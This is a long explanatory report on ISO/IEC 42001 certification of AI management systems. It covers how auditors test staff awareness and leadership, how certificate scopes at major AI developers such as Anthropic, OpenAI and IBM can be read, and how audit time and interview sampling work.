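| How can you report a concern without going through your manager? | 28 (35%) | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.1, if the company has adopted A.3.3 |
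| What is the most severe risk that the company has identified in its newest model? | 20 (25%) | Nowhere, for staff in general |

Given the sample size, probably between 35% and 55% of the 392 people who completed the course could answer the third question. Even at 55%, more than 170 of them could not.

An outside auditor who sees these results and then interviews staff could write:

Clause 7.3 requires people who work under the organization's control to be aware of the implications of not conforming with the AI management system requirements. In the company's own test, 44 of 80 people could not describe any of these implications, and neither could 7 of the 12 people interviewed from four teams. The company has had the test results for two months and has not acted on them.

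Clause 7.3 sets no pass mark, and if 90% had answered correctly, the auditor would have little reason to object. The company could also argue that people may understand a rule without being able to recall it in a test. But more than half failed, and the interviews support the test result, so the finding should stand. The first question is less clear, as auditors would differ over whether 65% is enough.

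The eight people who did not take the course are easier for the auditor to write up than the dozens who finished it and learned little. Clause 7.3 does not require a course, but the company's procedure does, so the auditor can record a breach of that procedure. If the procedure had set a target of 95% completion, the auditor would have had nothing to record.

The auditor could also consider clause 7.2, but only if the company used the course to give people competence they lacked, not just to raise general awareness. Clause 7.2 would then require the company to evaluate whether the course worked, and a completion rate is not evidence of that.

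The company can show that it emailed everyone about the reporting channel in January. It has communicated the control, so the auditor cannot record a nonconformity under clause 6.1.3 just because most people forgot. If the company has adopted A.3.3 but has no arrangements for monitoring whether the channel is effective, the auditor could record one under clause 8.1 instead.

The weakest result, on the model's most severe risk, is the hardest to write up. The auditor cannot fail the company just because its accountants do not know the answer. But suppose the 80 people include ten who test or release models, and only four of those ten answered correctly. If the company has determined that their jobs require this knowledge, the other six answers are evidence of a failure under clause 7.2. If it has not, the auditor would have to argue that the knowledge is necessary, which should not be difficult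 in the case of someone who approves releases.

No clause required the company to run this test. Without it, the auditor would have seen a 98% completion rate and would have had to find the problem through interviews. A company that tests its staff honestly can create evidence against itself, but it can also benefit. If this company had rewritten the course and the next results had been better, the auditor would have had good evidence that the management system works.

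### When AI agents do the work

Clauses 7.2 and 7.3 apply to persons, but at leading developers, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work these clauses were meant to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude also reviews every proposed change to the company's codebase, and that in April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration of Claude doing research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership puts the share of AI-written code above 90% when it counts scripts and experimental code, and quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months.

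Other developers report similar changes. As of April 2026, AI generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that use of these agents among non-developers grew 137-fold.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a coding agent is one of the AI systems the company uses. The company has to consider it when assessing risks, and several controls in Annex A can apply to it. A.4.4 calls for documenting tools, A.6.2.4 for defining how to verify and validate a system, and A.6.2.8 for deciding when to keep event logs. But the company does not have to show that the agent is competent under clause 7.2. When an agent takes over an engineer's coding, clause 7.2 no longer covers that work, and the safeguards on it depend on the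 risk assessment and the controls the company selects.

Clause 7.2 still covers the people who instruct the agents, review their output and approve the result, but the competence they need has changed. A company that requires reviewers to have five years of programming experience may be collecting evidence of how well they write code, when their job is now to judge code that nobody on the team wrote.

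Job titles have also become a poorer guide to what people do. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, it found security staff using Claude to analyse unfamiliar code, and alignment and safety staff using it to build data visualizations. Competence records organized by job title may leave out the work that staff are least trained to do.

There is some evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 participants in which those with AI help scored 0.89 on a coding task, compared with 0.69 for those without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the other group. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a randomized experiment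 by Shen and Tamkin in which AI help with unfamiliar coding tasks lowered later skill scores by 17%, and the people who delegated everything to the AI learned least.

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey of professionals in which 64.2% named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem, and the same share named declining skills. These are opinions, and the survey did not measure anyone's ability.

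*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. In its experiment, AI help made no significant difference to how well people understood code. However, participants got full marks on about half of the tasks, so the quiz may have been too easy to detect a difference. None of this research measured reviewers at a frontier developer, and recalling a line of code is a different skill from finding a dangerous fault in it. Still, the research gives a company reason to check its reviewers' skills instead of assuming that those skills last.

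Good work is also weaker evidence of competence than it used to be. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while one builds skill and the other lets the AI replace practice. Its results are consistent with the idea that the difference between them can show up in contests that prohibit AI.

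A developer could apply the same idea to reviewers. It could plant ten faults in a change written by an agent and require each reviewer to find eight without AI help. It could then repeat the exercise with the reviewers' usual tools to measure how well the reviewer and the tools catch faults together. If the developer made this its criterion under clause 7.2, an auditor could ask for the scores.

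Competent reviewers also need time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that code review becomes a bottleneck after firms adopt AI agents. Reviews take longer, and a larger share of changes need revision. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. Anthropic believes this figure overstates the real productivity gain. Still, if human review time stayed the same while the amount of code grew eightfold, each line would get, on average, one-eighth of the attention.

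Automated review can take over part of this work. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. Someone still has to decide which changes a person must also read, and examine the faults the automated reviewer misses. Those decisions affect AI performance, so clause 7.2 applies to the people who make them, and an auditor can ask what competence the company requires of them.

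## Reading the scope of a certificate

The requirements on leaders, staff and reporting channels apply only within the scope of the AI management system, which the organization sets itself. A developer can announce that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether that scope covers everything it does or a single product.

### How an organization sets its scope

Under clause 4.3, the organization must determine the boundaries of its management system and what the system applies to, and put this scope in writing. It must consider its own circumstances and the needs of interested parties, which it works out under clauses 4.1 and 4.2. The clause doesn't set a minimum size for the scope, or require the organization to publish it or explain what it left out.

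Clause 4.1 requires the organization to determine its roles for the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists the standard's roles as provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authority. A producer designs, develops and tests AI systems, a provider offers products or services based on them, and a customer uses them. A developer that trains a model, sells access to it and has its own engineers write code with it is all three. The roles affect which controls make sense. Controls on training data matter a great deal to a producer, but a firm that only buys finished tools can often justify excluding most of them.

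ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to check these choices. It must identify the client's roles and ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also ensure that the client's risk assessment covers any links to services or activities partly outside the scope, such as computing facilities shared with another organization. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body uses to assess certification bodies, quotes these rules.

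These rules make it hard for a company to certify a chatbot while leaving out the team that tests it, but they don't stop the company from leaving a more dangerous system out of the scope altogether.

They also support two readings when a product division builds on a model that a separate research division trains. One auditor could treat training as a significant process for the product and insist on including it. Another could treat the research division much like an outside supplier and ask only how the product division assesses the models it receives.

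### When only one division is in scope

Because top management means the people who run the certified part, a partial scope can leave the chief executive out of the audit.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 800 work in the research division that trains its models. Another 150 work in a division that sells an AI assistant to accountants, under a vice-president two levels below the chief executive. The developer obtains certification only for the division that sells the assistant.

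The vice-president alone can now count as top management. She carries out the eight duties in clause 5.1, establishes the AI policy and holds the management reviews. The auditor does not need to interview the chief executive, and could not record a nonconformity just because the chief executive has never read the policy.

| Subject | Whole company in scope | Only the accounting division in scope |
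|---|---|---|
| Who must demonstrate leadership | The chief executive and senior executives | The vice-president |
| Whose competence the auditor checks | Everyone whose work affects AI performance, including those who train models | People working for the division whose work affects its AI performance |
| A decision to train a much larger model | Inside the system | Outside the system |
| A dangerous test result in the research division | Relevant to the company's risk assessment | Relevant only if it affects the assistant |

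Pressure from above can still come up in the audit. If the chief executive cuts the division's budget and the vice-president can no longer pay for testing, she has trouble showing that resources are available, and the auditor can record that failure whoever caused it. But the auditor would examine the effect on one product, not how the chief executive weighs safety against cost across the company.

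A company can have good reasons to choose a partial scope. If it has twenty product lines, it may sensibly start with the one whose customers ask for a certificate. Oracle reports that Schellman certified several separate AI management systems at Oracle America, Inc., including those for cloud AI services, health services and life sciences. For health services, it also gives its roles, AI provider and AI producer. A hospital can therefore identify the system that matters to it, which it could not do if Oracle said only that it was certified.

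### How to read a certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, specifies what every certificate must contain. ISO/IEC 42006 adds two items for AI: the version of the statement of applicability, which lists the organization's controls, and a statement that the certificate does not authorize anyone to label products, processes or services.

*Certificate No. 450027* (2026) is a public example, issued by the certification body LL-C to Auditdata A/S, a company in Copenhagen. A customer could read it in this order.

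1. Compare the legal entity and address with those in your contract. This certificate names Auditdata A/S at one address. It gives no assurance about a parent company, a subsidiary or an office elsewhere.

2. Read the scope wording closely, especially the verbs. Auditdata's scope covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and the improvement of products. It also covers the use of AI in consulting and in internal processes. Whether it covers an AI feature built into a product that Auditdata sells is less clear, so a buyer of such a feature should ask.

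3. Look for the roles. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit programme to identify them, but they are not among the items a certificate must show. Auditdata's certificate does not name any, although the word "use" suggests the role of customer. The company can tell you which roles the auditors examined.

4. Note the version of the statement of applicability, here version 02 of 12 March 2026. Under ISO/IEC 42006 this document defines the scope of certification, yet a reader of the certificate sees only its number and date. Ask for the document, or at least for the list of excluded controls. If the company sends a later version, ask whether the auditors have reviewed the changes.

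5. Identify the certification body and the accreditation body behind it. An accreditation mark is usually a logo, and the wording of this certificate names no accreditation body, so a buyer who finds no mark should ask LL-C. Ask also when the certification body gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular, because accreditation for quality or information security does not carry over.

6. Check the dates, then the current status. The last day of the on-site audit was 2 April 2026, LL-C made its decision on 9 April, and the certificate runs until 8 April 2029. The first follow-up audit is due by 9 April 2027. A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires, so the printed date is not enough. LL-C provides a code for checking validity online.

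The questions about excluded controls and accreditation dates come from *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks of such claims. Its reasons are still sound. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies used more general requirements in the meantime. An early certificate therefore provides a different kind of assurance, though it still has some value.

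A buyer who relies on a public register could wrongly conclude that an accreditation does not exist. When Tesseract Academy searched 9,278 records from the register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, it found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001. Yet the British Standards Institution had announced its UKAS accreditation for that standard nine months earlier, on 17 November 2025. CEPA gives the date as January 2026, but the November date is more reliable because it comes from the announcement itself.

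### What stays confidential

Anyone can ask a certification body about the status of a certificate. According to the rules that NABCB quotes, the certification body must also provide the client's name, its city and country, the standard and the scope. The client can have some of this withheld in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. A journalist or customer who cannot find the scope of a developer's certificate online can therefore ask the certification body for it.

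Almost everything else is confidential unless the client publishes it, including the audit report, any nonconformities, the names of the people interviewed and the contents of the statement of applicability. Companies have more reason to announce a clean audit than one that found ten nonconformities, so published results are probably better than average.

The auditors may not see everything. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client has records, source code or raw data that are too sensitive to show. If the auditors need this material for an adequate audit, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. If they decide they do not need it, the certificate need not mention the material they did not see.

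The rules also forbid a certified company to imply that its certificate covers activities outside the scope or that the certification body has certified a product. If the scope shrinks, the company must amend its advertising. The certification body must act against misleading claims.

### What the large developers have certified

CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The table below shows what each company has said publicly about the scope of its certificate, except for Google, where the description is CEPA's.

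| Company | What the certificate or system covers | Date given | Research, training or internal deployment named in the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system", with no products listed | Announced 13 January 2025 | No |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as producer and provider | None | No, although the producer role implies development |
| Google Cloud | Parts of its AI operations | None | No |
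| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot | None | No |
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Announced November 2024 | No |
| IBM | Granite language models | None | No, although IBM develops these models itself |

The certificates may be worded more specifically than these public descriptions. The exact wording would matter most for internal deployment, because a developer's staff may work with a new model for weeks or months before customers can use it, and a scope limited to products might not cover that period.

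#### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman had issued its certificate under accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body. The company presented the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and mentioned testing, monitoring and oversight. The announcement doesn't state the certificate's scope, so a reader can't tell whether the management system covers the whole company or only the teams behind certain products.

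Two other public pages don't settle the question. An Anthropic support article lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and refers readers to a separate article about its consumer plans. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the legal entity but doesn't state the scope. The registry entry is dated 21 October 2025, nine months after the announcement. The two dates don't necessarily conflict, because the later one is when someone created or renewed the entry, not the date of the certificate.

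Anthropic announced that the certificate was available on its Trust Center, and Schellman would have to give the scope to anyone who asked. According to Tesseract Academy, ANAB accredited Schellman for the standard on 24 September 2024, less than four months before the announcement. ISO/IEC 42006 had not yet come out. If the certificate follows the usual three-year cycle, it expires around the start of 2028.

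#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page contains the most informative scope statement of the six. It covers consumer and business products, mentions models, and lists two roles for OpenAI. As a producer, OpenAI should have to show auditors how it develops the models in scope, which probably includes training. The statement does not list customer as a role, so it gives no assurance about how OpenAI's own staff use AI. It is also unclear whether "consumer and business AI products and models" includes unreleased research models.

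OpenAI's public pages are not fully consistent about the certificate. The security page has a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified", but the text beside it states only that OpenAI maintains an AI management system, which a company can do without a certificate. The same page does refer to certifications for information security. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated 28 July 2026, has columns for two other ISO standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

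The omissions are weak evidence against a certificate. The matrix also has no column for PCI-DSS, a payment-security standard that the security page lists, so it is not a complete inventory. The portal's introduction may be out of date. OpenAI probably holds a certificate, given the badge and CEPA's list, but none of these three pages gives its number, issuer or date. A customer who needs to rely on the certificate should ask for those details.

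#### Microsoft, AWS, Google and IBM

Microsoft names its certification body, Mastermind, and the body that accredits Mastermind, the International Accreditation Service. It wrongly calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited", because ISO does not accredit anyone. Microsoft also describes Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot as achieving certification in the announcement's headline, which is imprecise because the standard applies to the system Microsoft uses to manage them.

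Microsoft's scope includes Azure OpenAI models, which OpenAI trains and Microsoft offers through its cloud. The same model can therefore fall under two companies' management systems. Microsoft's auditors could ask how Microsoft assesses and monitors the model, but only an audit of OpenAI could examine how OpenAI trained it or decided to release it. A customer who cares about those decisions needs OpenAI's certificate as well as Microsoft's.

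AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers four named services. One of them, Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. AWS completed its first follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings. This is favourable evidence about how AWS manages those four services, but it isn't evidence about the developers whose models AWS hosts.

CEPA names Google's cloud business as the certificate holder and does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. It is therefore unclear whether the certificate's scope includes the people who train those models.

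IBM's certificate has a narrow and clearly described scope. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, state that it applies to the Granite language models, which IBM publishes for anyone to use. Schellman carried out the audit, and the process took less than three months and produced no nonconformities. The small scope probably helped, since fewer teams and systems have to meet the requirements. Readers can't extend the result to IBM's other AI work.

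#### xAI, Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers

CEPA's list does not include xAI, Meta, Mistral or any Chinese developer. They may still hold certificates, because CEPA does not present the list as complete and a company can hold a certificate for one division without publicizing it.

The main international database, IAF CertSearch, can't settle the matter either. Tesseract Academy points out that it does not let users list all the certificates a certification body has issued. A certificate may also be missing from the search results only because nobody uploaded it. The practical course is to ask the developer for a certificate number and check it with the issuer.

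### How many certificates exist

ISO has not published a worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) describes the annual ISO Survey, the usual source for such figures, as a count of certificates from certification bodies that IAF's members have accredited, so it excludes those from unaccredited bodies. The latest survey is for 2024, according to IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence* page.

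GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarizes the results for 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The totals include 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. Low numbers alone don't explain the omission, because the list includes a standard with only 26 certificates.

Even a figure from the survey would need careful interpretation. Between 2023 and 2024, the survey's count of quality certificates rose by 76% and its count of workplace safety certificates by 193%. Such large increases in one year are probably due more to changes in which certification bodies reported than to new certificates.

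IAF CertSearch counts certificates by standard and updates the counts monthly. IAF (2025) reported more than 2.55 million certificates across all standards, from 2,335 participating certification bodies, but the database is incomplete. In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, tells certification bodies in Germany that it will not object if they upload nothing, and warns that uploading voluntarily may breach accreditation law. A count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from this database is therefore best read as a minimum. It would also treat a certificate for one product the same as a certificate for a whole company.

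## How the certification audit is carried out

Once a company has settled the scope of its AI management system, it can apply to a certification body for an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets out the steps for auditing any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. Together they set a three-year cycle, with an initial audit in two stages, a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. The checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation body, quotes most of the rules below.

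### Application

The applicant tells the certification body what scope it wants certified, where it operates, what its processes are, and what staff and technical resources it has. It must also disclose outsourced work that affects conformity and name any consultant who helped with the management system. The certification body then checks whether it is competent to do the audit. If it declines the application, it must explain why.

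The certification application affects how well auditors can later examine executives' behaviour and staff knowledge, though it doesn't ask about either. The scope determines who counts as top management, and the headcount largely determines how much time the auditors get. The applicant's answer about its use of consultants also helps the auditors. If a consultant wrote the AI policy and drafted the first minutes, the auditor has good reason to ask executives to explain both in their own words.

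### How many days the auditors get

Certification bodies measure the size of an audit in auditor days, where one auditor day is one auditor working for one day. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (April 2026) refers certification bodies to Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 and distinguishes between AI producers, providers, users, and clients with multiple roles. A heading in the final draft of that standard, ISO/IEC (2025), shows that the people to count are those under the organization's control who are involved in AI life cycle processes.

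Sensiba, an audit firm, has published a table of auditor days that it attributes to the standard. These are some of its rows.

| People in AI work | Producer | Provider or user | Multiple roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A developer that has 150 people doing AI work and that trains a model, sells access to it and uses it internally would need 17.5 audit days. If the certification body treated it only as a producer, it would need 13, about a quarter fewer.

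The accreditation bodies NABCB and Accredia (Italy) confirm the method but not these figures, since both refer certification bodies to the annexes without reprinting the numbers. Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026) adds that the certification body must choose between two options in Annex B according to risk. Two competent firms could therefore reach different totals for the same client.

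The label on one column, "AI Developer or Provider", also suggests that Sensiba's figures come from a draft. NABCB's January edition of the same criteria (2026), which still provided for using the draft standard, has the same label. The April edition, which NABCB revised to match the published standard, has only "AI Provider". The numbers may not have changed along with the label, but a client that wants to be sure should ask its certification body for the calculation, since the body has to record and justify the audit time.

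Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, far fewer than a large frontier developer employs. In the last few rows of the producer column, each increase of about 40% in headcount adds one day. Going from 175 people to 2,000 takes about seven such increases, so a rough extrapolation gives 20 days for a producer. The same method gives about 28 days for a developer with multiple roles. The final draft also provides for adjusting the baseline, so the real figure for a complex client could be higher.

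On these estimates, audit time per person falls steeply as the organization grows. Thirteen eight-hour days for 150 people is about 42 minutes each, while 20 days for 2,000 people is less than five minutes each. Auditors do not need to meet everyone, and a second team that follows the same procedure as the first takes less work to audit. But the total also includes time for writing the report and for discussions among the auditors.

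The headcount rule fits the awareness clause poorly because clause 7.3 applies to everyone who works under the organization's control, while the calculation counts only people in AI work. Sensiba advises including risk, compliance and IT support staff, and converting contractors and part-timers to full-time equivalents. Even so, the audit of a company with 2,000 employees, 150 of them in AI work, would be sized for 150 people. The headcount also leaves out AI agents. If a developer replaced half its testers with agents, the baseline audit time could fall, although the auditors would have no less to examine.

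### What auditors must know

ISO/IEC 42006 sets these minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
- at least ten audit days or three management system audits, within the past five years

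A team leader must have taken part in all stages of at least three management system audits and gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had conducted that many when the standard came out. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

One year of AI-related work is little preparation for auditing a frontier developer, since an auditor could have spent it on a film recommendation system. Accredia partly addresses this by telling certification bodies to consider whether an auditor's experience is relevant and current, and to use tests or simulated audits to check that training worked. NABCB requires certification bodies to define technical areas for their auditors, and gives the example of a hospital client with a specialized cancer model.

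Between them, the auditors on a team must know all the controls in Annex A, understand machine learning, and be able to trace signs of incidents with serious negative effects on people back to the relevant parts of the management system. The last of these skills is the most useful for judging severe risk. On leadership, each auditor must understand AI governance structures and the links between policy, objectives and results. None of the AI-specific criteria requires experience in judging a safety culture or testing models for dangerous capabilities.

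A technical expert, accompanied by an auditor, can supply knowledge the audit team lacks. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes the expert's time from the audit duration. This is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 42006, which describes the times in Annex A as relating to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". A client could ask whether its 17.5 days include the expert's time.

The first developer certificates, including those of AWS and Anthropic, predate these criteria, but early auditors may still have had AI-specific rules. Under its January criteria, NABCB applied the draft until the final version came out, and Accredia ran pilot projects in the meantime. A customer with an early certificate can ask which rules the certification body followed and who was on the audit team.

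### Stage 1: documents and readiness

In stage 1, the auditors learn how the company has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. They obtain the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy and the risk assessment. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a guide for clients from the certification body LRQA, says the visit usually lasts two days. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* says it usually lasts one to two.

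During this visit, LRQA's auditors discuss the company's strategic direction and expected results with top management. They also review key roles, communication plans, and records of internal audits and management reviews. The visit is a good time to compare the AI policy with the business plan.

Competence and awareness get less attention in stage 1. LRQA's list of items for that stage includes neither, although it does include roles and communication plans, which relate to both. Auditors can still ask during the visit for competence criteria and a full staff list, which they will need to choose people to interview.

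The auditors then write a report, which the certification body must review before stage 2. They tell the client about anything that could become a nonconformity, and the certification body must consider how long the client needs to resolve it. The certification body must also tell the client what further types of records the auditors may want to examine. These steps are fair to the client and avoid wasted visits. They also give executives time to prepare. If the auditors notice in stage 1 that the chief executive has never attended a management review, the company can hold one with the chief executive present before stage 2.

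### Stage 2: evidence from daily work

In stage 2, the auditors look for evidence that the system works and that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They must use interviews, observation and records. LRQA expects the company to have completed at least one internal audit and one management review by this point.

To check competence, an auditor can start with a piece of work and trace it to the people who did it. For example, if five people signed the test report for a new model, the auditor can compare their records with the company's criteria for testers, then ask one of them why the test covered only English. This shows more about competence than certificates the training department has selected. To check awareness, the auditor asks people what the AI policy means for their work and what happens if they skip a required step.

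LRQA's auditors must report any findings on how involved senior managers are in the management system and how committed they are to it. But LRQA says the stage 2 meeting is usually with the senior representative who has overall responsibility for the system. If that person is the head of risk, the auditors could spend most of stage 2 without hearing from the chief executive. Clause 5.1 applies to top management as a whole, so the auditors have grounds to ask to meet its other members.

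If the auditors find signs of an immediate and significant risk, such as a danger to safety, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. They can then change the audit plan or end the audit. The rules for this situation do not mention telling a regulator or the public.

### How auditors test leadership

Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors should be able to apply ISO 19011, the general guidance on auditing management systems. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011 advises them to look for objective evidence of how far top management takes part in decisions about the system. It suggests examining policies, objectives, resources and communications, asking staff how engaged their leaders are, and interviewing the leaders themselves. It also advises auditors to look at leadership below the top level. The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group, an informal group of experts,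 has a paper on auditing top management in quality systems that recommends studying the business beforehand and checking executives' answers against other evidence.

Preparation matters for auditors as well as executives, because executives are used to answering difficult questions from investors and journalists. Executives know the date of the audit, can learn the auditors' names and backgrounds, and can object to a particular auditor. A good communications team could guess most of the questions. An answer is more convincing the better it agrees with evidence that the executive did not prepare.

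| Question to the chief executive | How easy it is to rehearse | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the AI policy commit the company to? | Very easy | Whether staff can name a decision that the policy affected |
| Why does managing AI risk matter here? | Very easy | Whether objectives and bonuses reflect the answer |
| Which request for safety staff or computing time did you last refuse, and why? | Harder, though an executive can pick a flattering case | The budget and the person who made the request |
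| What changed after the last management review? | Harder | Minutes, and the dates on the work that followed |
| When did someone last delay a release over a risk? | Hard if nobody ever has | The original launch schedule and the engineers involved |

Budgets are useful evidence because a company prepares them for its own purposes, not for the auditor. If the chief executive calls testing a priority, the auditor can ask for the last three budget requests from the head of testing. Suppose she asked for six testers and got one, while the product team got everything it wanted. She may have asked for too much, so this does not prove that top management failed to provide resources. But the chief executive should be able to explain the refusal, and the auditor can then ask the head of testing whether anyone gave her that explanation at the time.

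An auditor can compare a meeting's minutes with calendar entries, messages and budget changes from the same week, which are harder to polish before an audit. The auditor can also separately ask two people who attended what the main disagreement was. If neither can remember one, the meeting may have been a formality, or there may have been little to disagree about that quarter.

The order of interviews also matters, because an auditor who meets the chief executive only on the first morning cannot ask about what testers say on the third day. A second meeting of 20 minutes near the end of the audit would solve this, and the team leader can include it in the audit plan. If the chief executive cannot spare 20 minutes, that is also weak evidence about leadership.

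A company can also coach its staff by sending everyone a page of model answers the week before the audit, and people may repeat it word for word. The auditor can get past this by asking staff to describe their work before bringing in the policy, using questions that have no standard answer, such as "What did you do the last time a test result worried you?"

### What 15 interviews can show

Auditors cannot interview everyone, so they rely on samples. If a share *p* of staff is unaware of what clause 7.3 covers, and an auditor picks *n* people at random, the chance of meeting at least one unaware person is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 15 interviews, the chance is about 79% if 10% of staff are unaware and about 37% if 3% are unaware.

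| Share of staff unaware | Chance of meeting at least one in 15 interviews | Chance in 30 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 60% | 99 |
| 10% | 79% | 96% | 29 |
| 25% | 99% | over 99% | 11 |

The formula treats each pick as independent, which is close enough for a large staff. In a company of 400 with 40 unaware people, the exact chance that 15 interviews include at least one unaware person is 80%, compared with 79% from the formula.

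Fifteen interviews of 20 minutes each take five hours, or most of an auditor day. They will almost certainly reveal a widespread problem but will often miss a small one. Even if all 15 people answer well, as many as 18% of the staff could be unaware (at 95% confidence), or about 360 people in a company of 2,000.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the team leader to tell the client at the closing meeting that the audit evidence came from a sample, and the audit report must include a disclaimer saying so. LRQA also warns its clients that an area without findings may still have problems. The certificate does not have to carry such a warning, so a customer who sees only the certificate may never read it.

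#### When the client picks the interviewees

All these figures depend on random selection, which neither standard requires. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling". A guide from the client normally accompanies each auditor, and the guide's tasks can include arranging contacts and times for interviews. Guides must not influence the audit, but whoever chooses the interviewees strongly influences what the auditor hears.

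If the guide at the company of 400 picks 15 of the 360 people who know the policy, the auditor's chance of meeting an unaware person drops from 80% to zero. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a guide may naturally choose people who are easy to reach, speak confidently and have worked with the compliance team, and these people are also more likely to know the answers. Advance notice has a similar effect. If the chosen 15 read the policy the night before, and each person's chance of being unaware falls from 10% to 1% as a result, the auditor has only a 14% chance of meeting an unaware person.

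The auditor can easily choose interviewees at random by asking for a complete list of staff and contractors and drawing names on the day. If someone is absent, the auditor can draw another name. If the guide objects that a team is too busy, the auditor can interview that team later in the week. Remote work makes this easier because nobody has to travel between buildings.

Random selection can miss the people whose decisions carry the most risk. If three people in the company of 400 approve model releases, 15 random interviews have only an 11% chance of including any of them. An auditor concerned about severe risk should choose those three deliberately and select the other interviewees at random. ISO 19011 accepts both methods but states that samples chosen by judgment give no statistical measure of uncertainty. Interviews with the three approvers therefore show what those people know, but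 can't be used to estimate what the whole company knows.

#### One unaware person

Clause 7.3 requires people to be aware, so on a strict reading a single unaware person would be enough for a nonconformity. But an auditor has good reasons to look further first. The person may have just started, misunderstood the question or panicked. One wrong answer out of 15 is also weak evidence about the company as a whole, because it is compatible with anything from well under 1% to about 32% of staff being unaware.

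A sensible auditor would next interview more people from the same team and find out how the company informs new staff. If four more people answer well and the person who did not has an introduction booked for Thursday, the auditor can reasonably record no nonconformity. If nobody on the night shift has heard of the policy, the auditor has a finding even though the other teams did well.

The person's role also matters. A receptionist who cannot explain the AI policy counts as one person in the sample, and so does a manager who approves releases without knowing what happens if a team skips a risk assessment. The manager's gap would be serious even if it were the only one found, and the auditor could also consider clause 7.2 on competence.

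### Grading the findings

An auditor must record a nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an auditor who concludes that a requirement is unmet must not record the problem as an opportunity for improvement.

LRQA classes a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is absent or the company has failed to implement or maintain it. It also classes as major any situation that raises significant doubt about the company's ability to achieve its policy, objectives or public commitments. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that needs attention but has not yet significantly harmed the system.

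Under these definitions, a company whose top management has never held a management review should get a major nonconformity. Missing competence records for two of 40 testers would probably be a minor one. Grading is harder if half the interviewees do not know the policy, because one auditor might blame a weak training course while another might conclude that the company has not implemented clause 7.3 at all.

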